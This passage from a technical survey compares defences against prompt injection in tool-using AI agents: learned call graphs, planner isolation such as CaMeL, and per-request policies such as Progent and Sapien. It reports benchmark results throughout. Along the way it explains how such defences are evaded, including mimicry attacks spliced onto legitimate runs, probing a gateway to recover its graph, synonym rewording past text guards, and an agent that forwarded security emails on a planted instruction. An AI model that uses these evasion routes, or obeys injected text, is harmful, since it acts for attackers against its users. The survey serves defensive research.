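When the agent runs, the enforcer permits a call if the path to it is in the graph and at least one group's rule accepts the call's input. Otherwise it raises an alert and tells the model to stop, and in critical cases it terminates the agent.

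Abaev and colleagues tested two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent, both running on GPT-4.1. Each had 60 staging runs, followed by 40 legitimate cases and 10 that violated the policy:

| | Violations missed | Legitimate cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 0 of 10 | 5 of 40 |
| IT support | 2 of 10 | 3 of 40 |
| Both | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Twenty violations are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. With two misses, the exact 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%, so the result is consistent with both an excellent monitor and one that misses almost a third of violations.

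The test also provides little evidence about the graph. Most of the violations in Abaev and colleagues' examples are bad inputs, such as a malformed email address, a folder of program files, or a complaint about a slow computer that includes a command to list all users on the network. The learned patterns might catch these without any rule about order. The patterns also depended heavily on the amount of data. With 10 staging runs, the pattern for a file-writing tool accepted almost any text, and it became restrictive only with 60.

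Four of the eight false rejections came from unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other four from legitimate workflows missing from the staging runs. Six more legitimate cases failed because the model made up file names or proposed irrelevant tools. The enforcer flagged these too, but Abaev and colleagues counted them separately because the tasks had already gone wrong.

### A longer memory, with limits on arguments

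*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, a firewall with an explicit setting, *w*, for the length of its memory. Each state of its automaton consists of the current tool and up to *w* tools before it, so a pairwise rule corresponds to *w* = 0. The default is *w* = 3. The profiler adds a transition for every step in the recorded runs and removes states with fewer than three recorded steps out of them, because so few examples give unreliable limits on arguments.

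Every transition also carries a check on the arguments, which Dang calls a guard:

- A number must lie within the recorded range, widened by 5% at each end.
- A value from a fixed set must match a recorded value exactly.
- For free text, a small language model converts the string into a vector, and the guard accepts it if the vector is close enough to the average of the recorded ones.

At run time, the gateway tracks the current state. If a tool call has a matching transition and passes the guard, the gateway forwards the call and moves to the next state. Otherwise, it blocks the call and stays in the current state. The median delay was 2.2 milliseconds for an agent with 10 tools.

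Dang illustrates the idea with a support agent that reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. An injected instruction to send an email right after reading the ticket fails because no recorded run skips the summary. A mimicry attacker would let the agent write the summary first, and then only the guard on the recipient's address could block the email.

The attacks came from Agent Security Bench, a collection of simulated agents with five types of standard attacks. Dang ran 1,000 attempts of each type in each scenario. The table shows attack success in three scenarios with structured workflows: customer service, operating-system automation and database administration. PromptArmor is a filter that inspects the agent's input, and Aegis is a scanner that checks each tool call without considering the order of earlier calls.

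| Defence | Indirect injection | Multi-step data theft | All five types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 89.5% | 79.0% |
| PromptArmor | 15.0% | 75.0% | 32.9% |
| Aegis | 12.0% | 35.0% | 12.8% |
| Praetor | 4.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Praetor and Aegis | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The order of tool calls matters most when an attack takes several steps, but part of the effect doesn't depend on order. In the customer-service scenario, 42% of the blocked data thefts needed a tool that never appeared in the recorded runs, so a list of allowed tools would have stopped them. That share was only 15% in operating-system automation, where the agent has 45 tools.

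Praetor did worse on open-ended tasks: 8.6% of attacks succeeded against a travel planner and 12.6% against a research agent. The average over all five scenarios was 5.6%. Dang recommends the method for agents with a narrow task and a stable set of tools.

In another experiment, closer to a mimicry attack, Dang made 1,000 attack sequences by splicing harmful endings onto legitimate beginnings. Only 14 matched a path in the automaton, so the graph blocked the other 986. The text guards stopped all 14 by rejecting the attacker's addresses and database queries, but 14 cases are too few to show how reliable the guards are (the 95% interval for their failure rate reaches 23.2%). Dang also did not search for the overlap of *A* and *M*, so a more determined attacker might find paths that the splicing missed.

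Keeping the graph secret would not help much. An attacker who could make 100 test calls and see which ones the gateway allowed recovered 88% of the permitted transitions, including all those to the most sensitive tools. Even so, only 1.2% of these attacks succeeded, again because of the guards.

The text guards can miss attacks reworded with synonyms, because a synonym barely changes the vector. When Dang replaced words in attack arguments this way, 18% of 500 variants got through. Requiring sensitive arguments, such as file paths, to match recorded values exactly reduced this to 0.4%. That figure depends on someone having listed every sensitive argument; any argument missing from the list still gets the looser check. A later section covers designs that check where an argument came from instead of what it looks like.

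### Legitimate runs that nobody recorded

Dang also varied the memory length *w* in a test with 200 attacks that make three legitimate calls before the harmful one. All of the attacks succeeded with *w* = 1, 45% with *w* = 2 and none with *w* = 3. The failure rate for legitimate tasks rose from 2.0% at *w* = 3 to 3.2% at *w* = 4 and 7.1% at *w* = 5. The best setting probably depends on how these attacks were built, so a different agent, or an attacker who uses longer openings, may require a different *w*.

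False blocks increase because a longer memory splits the same recorded runs among more states. With 15 tools and *w* = 3, there are up to 15⁴ = 50,625 possible states. The customer-service automaton, learned from 500 runs, contained 450 of them, and any legitimate run that passes through a missing state fails. With 5,000 runs, the failure rate dropped from 2.0% to 0.2%, while attack success stayed low at 2.6%. The 2.0% figure is based on only two failures in 100 runs.

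Cho and colleagues give a formula for how many runs are enough under a pairwise rule. If the graph has *r* transitions, each of which appears in at least a fraction *p* of runs, then the record contains all of them with probability at least 1 − *δ* after

*N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/*δ*)

independent runs. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, *p* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, this comes to about 693 runs. AgentGuardian had 60 for each application. A transition that occurs in one run out of a hundred has a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of being absent from 60 runs, so it isn't surprising that unrecorded workflows caused half of the false rejections there.

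The record also goes out of date. When Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools, 24.0% of legitimate tasks failed. Adding 350 new sequences, each approved by a person, reduced this to 3.8% and required an estimated 8.75 hours of an analyst's time. Automatic updates would require less work, but an attacker could then get the monitor to accept an attack by repeating it. An attacker could also corrupt the original recording. A learned graph satisfies the definition of CFI only if the runs behind it count as trusted information, so Dang wants operators to record those runs in a closed test environment, using prompts the operators have written themselves.

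Recording more runs does not solve the Acme invoice problem, where a legitimate task and an attack produce the same calls in the same order. A learned graph describes everything the agent may do for any user, but contains no information about the current user's request.

*AGENT-SENTRY* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the record only for the clear cases. It collects both legitimate runs and runs under attack, then sorts their patterns into three graphs: legitimate, adversarial and ambiguous. It checks only actions with outside effects, such as sending an email, and compares each one with the full sequence of earlier calls that retrieved information, so padding cannot push the start of the run out of memory. It also considers whether the data behind each action came from the user or from something the agent retrieved.

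If a pattern is ambiguous or new, a separate check compares the proposed action with the user's request and the history of tool calls, without seeing any retrieved content. The check can therefore allow combinations that no developer foresaw. Sequeira and colleagues give the example of a banking agent that reads a lease and schedules the monthly payments listed in it. A strict learned graph would block that sequence unless someone had recorded it.

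On AgentDojo, the system blocked over 96% of attacks and preserved up to 98% of utility. On the benchmark that Sequeira and colleagues built, it blocked over 90% of attacks and preserved up to 95% of utility. Because the system also learns from attacks, it may do less well against attack methods that are not in its record. The check against the request is a small step towards writing a new policy for each request, which requires no recorded runs.

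## Fixing the plan before untrusted text is read

A plan can be specific to one request, unlike a graph learned from recorded runs. In planner isolation, a language model writes the plan from the user's request and other trusted information before the agent opens any emails or web pages, so text injected into them cannot change the plan.

If the plan is a short program, its calls and branches form the permitted control-flow graph, and other software can check them before any tool runs.

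### The two-model pattern

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, described an early version of this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). It divides the assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and passes values between the models.

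If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the assistant works as follows:

1. The privileged model requests the latest email, and the controller stores its text under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the user sees the summary.

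An injection in the email can corrupt the summary, but it cannot make the privileged model call a tool, because that model sees only the names `$VAR1` and `$VAR2`. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only chooses from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. An attacker might still influence the choice of category, but cannot use it to deliver new instructions.

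Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes all the protection. Users can also be tricked into pasting hostile text into their own requests.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out another weakness. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant then follows the planned steps but sends the document to the attacker.

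### How CaMeL runs a plan

The DeepMind researchers' own system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning", 2025), keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. According to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted version of Python, a language that models already write well. A custom interpreter then runs the program, calls the tools and tracks which variables derive from which others.

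For the request to forward the Acme invoice to accounting, the plan might be:

```
messages = search_mail("Acme invoice")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Which of these messages contains the Acme invoice?",
    messages, answer_type=MessageID)
forward_mail(invoice, to=ACCOUNTING)
```

As with the earlier plan for this request, no message can cause a payment or change the recipient. But the quarantined model reads every message the search returns, including the attacker's, and an injection can make it choose the fake invoice. The required answer type limits it to returning a message ID, but that doesn't help here because the fake invoice has a valid ID too.

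The attacker can do more if the worker asks the assistant to forward the invoice to the address given in it. The plan then has to extract the recipient from the mail, which is the weakness of the two-model pattern. CaMeL addresses this by attaching tags, called capabilities, to every value. These tags record the value's sources and who may read it, and any value computed from it inherits them. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. A policy might let `forward_mail` run only if the recipient comes from a trusted source. An address extracted from an email would fail this test, and the system could then ask the worker to approve it.

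| Attacker's aim | With the plan alone | With that policy as well |
|---|---|---|
| A payment | Impossible | Impossible |
| Mail to the attacker, when the worker named accounting | Impossible | Impossible |
| Mail to the attacker, when the address comes from the invoice | Possible | Only if the worker approves |
| A fake invoice sent to accounting | Possible | Possible |

Stopping the fake invoice would require another policy, such as a rule about whose messages the assistant may forward. Peters-Gill and colleagues' definition of control-flow integrity corresponds to CaMeL with no policies, shown in the middle column of the table. Branch steering also remains possible, as a later section discusses.

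The design also improves privacy, because the company that hosts the privileged model never receives the contents of the user's mail. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a smaller model running on the user's own computer could handle it.

Narisetty and colleagues report DeepMind's 2025 measurements of CaMeL. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a later section gives newer measurements.

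When the plan is fixed in advance, task completion and token use seem to depend heavily on how well the privileged model can program. In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Under attack, CaMeL completed 35.4% of tasks, compared with 48.3% for the undefended agent, and used about seven times as many tokens.

CaMeL also needs someone to write and maintain its policies. If the policies are strict, the user gets many approval requests, and Willison worries that people who see too many will start approving everything.

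### Changing the plan after reading data

Sometimes the right next step depends on what the agent finds. Suppose the mail search returns no Acme invoice because Acme uploaded it to a shared drive, and the plan does not include a search of the drive. ACE, DRIFT and Prompt Flow Integrity all start from trusted instructions, but they would handle this case differently:

| Design | May the plan change after the agent has read data? | Who approves the change? | If the mail search finds no invoice |
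|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | No | Nobody can | The task fails |
| DRIFT | Yes | Nobody for read-only calls; a language model for others, then the user | The agent may search the drive |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | Yes, if the trusted model asks to use what it found | The user | The user decides whether the result may guide the next step |

*ACE*, a paper by Li, Mallick and colleagues from the 2026 NDSS security conference, has the strictest rule because it also guards against malicious tools. It assumes that an attacker may have written one of the apps installed on the user's device, including the app's description. Peters-Gill and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted, but ACE's first planner doesn't see them. It reads the request, invents the tools the task would need, such as a "document loader" and a "text summarizer", and writes a program that uses them.

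A second planning step matches each invented tool with an installed app. It considers each pair separately, so one app's description cannot steer the planner away from a competing app. ACE then checks where the plan would send data. For example, if a plan loads bank details and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal data, ACE rejects it before anything runs. If no choice of apps passes the check, ACE stops with an error.

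In one test, a user asked for the fare from two ride-hailing apps. One app was malicious and returned an instruction to report an inflated price for its rival. An earlier defence, IsolateGPT, followed the instruction. ACE's program required each app to return a number, so it reported the rival's correct fare and a type error for the malicious app.

No attacker's app ran in the 1,054 cases of a standard injection benchmark. The agent called the right app in 84% of cases with GPT-4o and 61% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures are a generous measure of utility because the benchmark's apps are stubs and nobody checked whether the final answers were correct.

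DRIFT is much more permissive. Its planner writes the shortest sequence of calls that should complete the task and a checklist for each call's arguments. When the agent departs from this sequence, a language model classifies the new call as only reading data, changing data, or contacting someone else. Calls that only read data go ahead automatically. For the other two classes, a language model judges whether the call fits the user's request. If it does, DRIFT adds the call to the plan. Otherwise DRIFT asks the user, which counted as a refusal in the tests. Another model looks for instructions in tool results that conflict with the request, and DRIFT masks them before the agent continues.

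Li, Liu and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent running on GPT-4o-mini and tested it on AgentDojo:

| Agent | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that may change | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Plan that may change, with masking | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

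Letting the plan change recovered about three quarters of the utility lost by fixing it, but more than doubled the attack success rate. Adding masking then reduced that rate to below that of the fixed plan alone. The fixed plan did about as well as the changeable one on tasks of one or two calls, but its success rate fell sharply on tasks of three or more.

DRIFT does not provide control-flow integrity in the sense defined earlier, because something the agent reads can lead it to make a call that was not in the plan. Its security depends partly on language models correctly judging which calls are harmless and which fit the request. Even a read-only call can bring private data or more injected text into the agent's context. Li, Liu and colleagues tried two attacks designed to get past the defence, and the success rate rose only to about 2%. Both attacks targeted the masking step, so they provide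 little evidence about whether an attacker could fool the model that approves changes.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a trusted model that works step by step, as an ordinary agent does, but receives labels such as `#DATA0` in place of untrusted text. The model can pass a labelled value to a tool or have an untrusted model process it. To follow instructions in the text or choose its next action based on it, the trusted model must request the text itself. The system then shows the user the text, its source and its intended use, and adds the text to the trusted model's context only if the user approves.

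Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it. No planner can write those steps in advance, because they are in the guide. If the search returns a fake guide with a malicious script, the user can refuse it, but they have to judge whether the shell commands are safe and may not be a security expert. Once the user approves, the guide's text can influence any later call, so approving a fake guide by mistake gives the attacker the same opportunity as in an ordinary agent.

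The system also warns the user before an untrusted value goes into a sensitive call. Forwarding the Acme invoice would trigger this warning unless someone had marked the mailbox as trusted. Users can trust a source permanently, which reduces warnings but is risky for sources that outsiders can write to, such as a mailbox.

On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. The share of tasks that the agent completed securely rose from 27.8% for an ordinary agent to 55.7%.

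Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and found the same trade-off. They classify ACE as suitable only for tasks that the request fully specifies. Prompt Flow Integrity can handle tasks that depend on what the agent finds, but only with a person's help, while DRIFT can handle them without it. For a narrow job with serious consequences, such as paying invoices, stopping, as ACE does, is probably the safest choice.

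### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies one call at a time while the plan is running. If the last of ten calls breaks a policy, the first nine have already taken effect. A rule about order, such as "get approval before you disable an account", is also hard to enforce with a policy that checks only the current call.

Both problems have the same solution if software can analyse the whole plan first, but Python makes this difficult. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes the difficulty to features such as variables that can change type and errors that redirect execution, and recommends a small dedicated language with bounded loops and simple conditions. ACE, by Li, Mallick and colleagues, restricts its Python in a similar way, but they say they still cannot formally guarantee the result of its data check.

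*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks CaMeL's plans with a model checker, a program that tests whether every path through a finite-state model obeys a given rule. CaMeLoT turns the plan into such a model, with a state for each step and a transition wherever one step may follow another. Each state also records which tools have run and whether each argument comes from a trusted source. The model allows either branch where the plan branches and allows a loop to continue or stop after any round, which keeps the model finite.

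The rules are in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Nikolaou and colleagues use the example of an agent that helps a company's security team respond to alerts. It can isolate a computer from the network, which stops an intruder but also interrupts someone's work. The agent must therefore confirm that it has the right computer, or host, before isolating it:

**A**[ ¬`call_isolate_host` **U** `confirm_host_called` ]

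**A** means "on every path", ¬ means "not", and **U** means "until". So on every path through the plan, the agent makes no call to `isolate_host` until it has called `confirm_host`. Consider a plan that has these steps in the wrong order:

```
alert = get_last_alert(severity="HIGH")
scan_attachments(alert)
isolate_host("workstation-17")
confirm_host("workstation-17")
```

The model checker goes through the states in order:

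| Call | Has the agent confirmed the host yet? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `get_last_alert` | No | The rule holds so far |
| `scan_attachments` | No | The rule holds so far |
| `isolate_host` | No | The rule fails |

The check returns this path as a counterexample. CaMeLoT describes the problem in plain language to the privileged model, which writes a new plan, and the check starts again. No tool has run yet, so there is nothing to undo. The new plan passes if it calls `confirm_host` before `isolate_host`.

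The exact wording of a rule matters. In standard temporal logic, "until" also requires the awaited event to happen eventually. A plan that dismisses a false alarm without confirming any host would therefore break this rule, even though it isolates nothing. Another form used in the paper avoids this by requiring only that any call to `isolate_host` come after a call to `confirm_host`:

**AG**( `call_isolate_host` ⇒ `confirm_host_called` )

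**AG** means "in every state on every path".

Ignoring the conditions on branches can also make the check too strict. Suppose a plan confirms the host if the alert is serious, and a later line isolates the host if the alert is serious. The plan is safe because both conditions have the same answer. But the model of the plan includes a path that skips the first step and takes the second, so CaMeLoT rejects the plan. Wagner and Dean warned about such impossible paths in models of ordinary programs, where they let attacks through. Nikolaou and colleagues expect that a false alarm will often require one extra round of planning.

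Checking the whole plan also allows rules that require the agent to make certain calls. One such rule is that the agent must eventually resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. A monitor that can only block calls cannot enforce this rule, because the agent breaks it by omitting a call.

#### How much the check covers

Nikolaou and colleagues first tried to reproduce CaMeL's own policies for AgentDojo as rules about plans. They fully reproduced 22 of the 28. The other six depend on facts unknown before the plan runs, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to enforce those policies during the run.

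They then ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no injections. "Fail" in the table means that the system allowed the plan but it did not do what the user wanted:

| Suite | Tasks | Both pass | Both block | Only CaMeLoT passes | Only CaMeL passes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 22 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Banking | 16 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
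| Travel | 20 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Slack | 21 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 97 | 42 | 17 | 9 | 7 | 22 |

CaMeL and CaMeLoT both failed on 22 tasks and agreed on 59 of the other 75. Most of the disagreements arose because CaMeL blocked a plan over something it could know only at run time. CaMeL alone allowed seven plans, probably because CaMeLoT treats a value as untrusted whenever its source is uncertain before the run. The source is uncertain for most of the data in Workspace, such as calendar entries that the user or an outsider may have written.

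All 97 tasks were legitimate, so every blocked plan stopped work that the user wanted done. Both systems blocked 17 plans. In practice, CaMeL could prompt the user for approval in some of these cases, which would let the task go ahead but interrupt the user more often.

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote seven rules for the security team's agent and, for each rule, a plan that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL's policies can naturally express, so the result shows that CaMeLoT's checker works but is not a fair comparison of the two systems. The simplified version tracked only whether a value was trusted. The full CaMeL also records each value's source, so it might have caught the unconfirmed host with a policy requiring the hostname to come from `confirm_host`.

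In a further test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans. In one request, a hurried user told the agent to isolate the computer without the approval. CaMeLoT caught the unsafe plan in all four cases, and CaMeL caught none. The plans were unsafe because of what the user asked for, with no injected text involved. An employer could use rules like CaMeLoT's to constrain its users, which a plan derived from their requests cannot do.

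CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the request, to catch a plan that is safe but does the wrong thing. A language model reads the request and fills in one of ten templates, such as "*b* is allowed only after *a*" or "only these tools may change anything". Ordinary code then translates the filled-in template into temporal logic. The model identified exactly the right set of state-changing tools in 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

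The templates matter most for weaker models. When Nikolaou and colleagues had models write the logic directly, GPT-4.1 nano produced entirely valid rules for only 12 of the 97 tasks, mostly because it used names that did not exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced entirely valid rules for 96 tasks without the templates and for all 97 with them. But valid rules can still be wrong. Even with the templates, Haiku misjudged which changes the user wanted in about one task in ten.

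## Writing a policy over call sequences for each request

Planner isolation works poorly when the right next step depends on what the agent reads. Another approach lets an ordinary agent read everything and choose any sequence of calls that a policy permits. A second language model writes the policy from the user's request before the agent starts, and a monitor in the harness checks every call against it.

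### Tool lists and rules for single calls

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed this arrangement at Google, under the name Conseca, in *Contextual Agent Security*. The model that writes the policy is given the user's request, the tool documentation and any other information the developer trusts, such as folder names, but never the contents of an email or file. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, what the arguments must look like, and why. Ordinary code enforces these rules. If the code rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

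The simplest such policy is a list of allowed tools. For the request to forward the Acme invoice to accounting, the list would contain `search_mail` and `forward_mail`. No injected text could then cause a payment, but the agent could forward any message to any address. Conseca's prototype is stricter because it also matches arguments against patterns. A rule that `forward_mail` may only send to accounting would keep the invoice from going to the attacker.

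Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. With a policy, the agent completed 12.0 tasks on average, compared with 14.0 without one. They also planted an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without Conseca, the agent forwarded these messages even when the user had only asked it to categorise mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Because the test used only one planted message, it illustrates the idea but doesn't measure how well it works.

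Conseca checks each call independently of the calls before it. As Tsai and Bagdasarian point out, sending one email is harmless but flooding an inbox is not, and every email in the flood passes the same check. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of several payments that are each under a limit but together exceed it. In the Acme case, a hijacked agent could forward the whole mailbox to accounting through a series of individually permitted calls.

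### Changing the rules during a run

A policy written in advance may also be too narrow. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed, nobody knows which tools the agent needs until it has read the list.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles this case by letting a language model propose new rules as the agent works. The first policy permits only a search for Alice's email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting messages. After the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, another update restricts messages to that name.

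The model that proposes updates reads tool results, so injected text can lead it to propose a harmful rule. Progent therefore compares each new policy *P′* with the old one, *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* permits, the update takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a call that *P′* permits and *P* does not. If it finds one, the update needs approval. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval. But the solver only compares the two policies, so it cannot check whether the first one suited the request.

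On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every update approved automatically. The first policy alone, with no updates, reduced it to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every update that added permissions, which only 6% of updates did. In an independent test with a weaker model, Narisetty and colleagues also found a large reduction, which held against an attack they had adapted to Progent.

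Automatic approval is more dangerous when the task depends on what the agent reads. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do, so *Trident* introduces a benchmark, ReplanInject, in which 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to untrusted content. When every update was approved, attacks on Progent succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs on ReplanInject, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.6% on AgentDojo. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) had warned that hostile tool results might cause the update step to relax the rules.

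Progent's rules can change between calls, but each version still checks only a call's tool and arguments. The rules cannot directly require the agent to forward one message and then stop.

### Sapien's policy language

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a newer Google system whose policies cover the whole sequence of calls. Each policy is a regular expression in which tool calls take the place of letters:

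| Notation | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| `a . b` | call `a`, then `b` |
| `a + b` | call either `a` or `b` |
| `a*` | call `a` any number of times, or not at all |
| `a ∥ b` | do both, with their steps interleaved in any order |

The monitor permits a call if the calls so far, followed by the new one, form the start of a sequence the policy allows. Interleaving is useful when the user asks for several unrelated things, because one short expression covers every order in which they can run. Five jobs, each with two steps in a fixed order, can run in 113,400 orders.

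**Variables.** An agent often learns the right argument only while it is working. Sapien can therefore save the result of a call under a name and test later calls against it. A policy for the Acme request might be:

```
(search_mail@found)* .
forward_mail(message=PREDICATE(is_acme_invoice), to=ACCOUNTING)

def is_acme_invoice(id):
    return any(m.id == id and "Acme" in m.sender and m.attachments
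               for search in found for m in search.result)
```

The agent may search any number of times, with any query, and `found` collects the results. It may then forward one message to accounting. That message must have appeared in the search results, have "Acme" in the sender's name, and include an attachment. The policy permits no further calls after that.

| Attacker's aim | Tool list | Rules for single calls | This Sapien policy |
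|---|---|---|---|
| A payment | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The invoice sent to the attacker | Permitted | Blocked | Blocked |
| The whole mailbox sent to accounting | Permitted | Permitted | Blocked |
| A fake invoice sent to accounting | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted if the sender's name includes "Acme" |

The fake invoice can get through because the model that wrote the policy had no access to the mailbox or to Acme's real address.

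A per-request policy also avoids two weaknesses of learned graphs: extra searches cannot erase the monitor's record of how the run began, and permitting a payment for one request does not permit it for another.

**Holes.** Suppose Bob asks the agent to do the tasks on his to-do page. The policy permits one call to fetch the page, followed by a hole. When the page arrives, Sapien gives its contents to the policy-writing model as a new instruction and inserts the resulting policy into the hole. If the page lists the Acme invoice and a summary of some notes for Alice, the new part permits forwarding one message and sending one email to Alice.

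This lets the contents of a page shape the policy. Tiffany and colleagues argue that Bob has delegated his instructions to the page, and that anyone who can edit it could add a malicious task without tricking a model. The argument is convincing for a list that only Bob can edit, but weaker for an email thread or shared document, where a stranger may be able to add a line. Filling a hole from such a source removes control-flow integrity for that part of the run.

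**Questions to a judge.** Code cannot check whether the email to Alice faithfully summarises the notes. A policy can instead ask a language model a yes-or-no question, showing it only the notes and the draft email. Text in the notes might trick this judge into answering yes. But the answer can only restrict what the rest of the policy permits, so the agent could still send at most one email, and only to Alice.

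### Following four calls through the automaton

To enforce a policy, Sapien compiles it into a nondeterministic finite automaton, which can keep several possible states open at once. Tiffany and colleagues illustrate this with a request to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and reply to a question from Bob. In outline, the policy is:

```
(search_mail@inv . forward_mail(...)) ∥ (search_mail@bob . reply_mail(...))
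```

In state (L₁, R₀), the agent has taken one step of the left-hand job and none of the right-hand one. Each job has two steps, so there are nine states.

Both jobs start with a search, and the policy doesn't restrict its wording, because the agent could reasonably look for "Acme" or "invoice". After a search, the monitor therefore cannot tell which job the call belongs to. It keeps each possibility as a separate configuration, which consists of a state and the values saved on the way there:

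| Call | Active configurations afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | (L₀, R₀), nothing saved |
| 1. Search for "Bob" | (L₁, R₀) with `inv` = result 1 |
| | (L₀, R₁) with `bob` = result 1 |
| 2. Search for "Acme" | (L₁, R₁) with `inv` = result 1, `bob` = result 2 |
| | (L₁, R₁) with `inv` = result 2, `bob` = result 1 |
| 3. Forward message 9 | (L₂, R₁) with `inv` = result 2, `bob` = result 1 |
| 4. Reply to message 7 | (L₂, R₂) with `inv` = result 2, `bob` = result 1 |

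After the second call, both configurations are in the same state, but the monitor keeps them separate because their saved values also affect what may come next. An ordinary automaton would merge them, since normally the state alone determines that. Message 9 is the Acme invoice and came from the second search, so the third call passes the check only in the configuration where `inv` holds result 2, and the monitor discards the other.

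If the agent had tried to forward Bob's message at that point, both configurations would have failed the check, so the monitor would have refused the call. It would also have refused a third search, because this policy allows only one search per job. If the agent might need more, the policy has to use the repetition operator.

When the monitor blocks a call, it identifies the argument that failed and shows the agent the code of the check. The agent also has the whole policy in its context from the start, so Sapien's security does not depend on keeping the rules secret.

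### Assuming that the agent is already hijacked

An ordinary attack success rate depends on both the policy and the model's resistance to injection. Tiffany and colleagues instead assume the attacker fully controls the agent, and ask whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. Wagner and Soto asked the same question about intrusion detectors.

The test trusts the model that writes the policy, provided no attacker-controlled text reaches it. Otherwise it assumes the worst: every judge answers yes, and a hole filled from text the attacker controls permits every call. It then decides each case in up to four steps:

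1. If the policy forbids a tool that the attack cannot do without, the attack fails.
2. If the policy admits the benchmark's own sequence of calls for the attack, the attack succeeds. Only AgentDojo supplies such sequences.
3. A language model that knows the policy and the goal searches for a permitted attack. If it finds one, the attack succeeds.
4. The researchers judge the remaining cases by hand.

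Tiffany and colleagues used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) introduced Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks across 32 applications. Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 26.8 rounds of tool calls per task. Toolathlon uses scripts to check the final state of the files and applications. It has no attacker goals, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212, each aimed at tools and data that the user's task needs. In one, the user wants interview feedback summarised, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire.

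They compared Sapien with a plain list of permitted tools, which a model also wrote for each request. This list is coarser than Conseca's prototype because it does not restrict arguments. The table shows the share of attacks that each kind of policy blocked:

| Model that wrote the policy | AgentDojo: tool list | AgentDojo: Sapien | Toolathlon: tool list | Toolathlon: Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
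| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |

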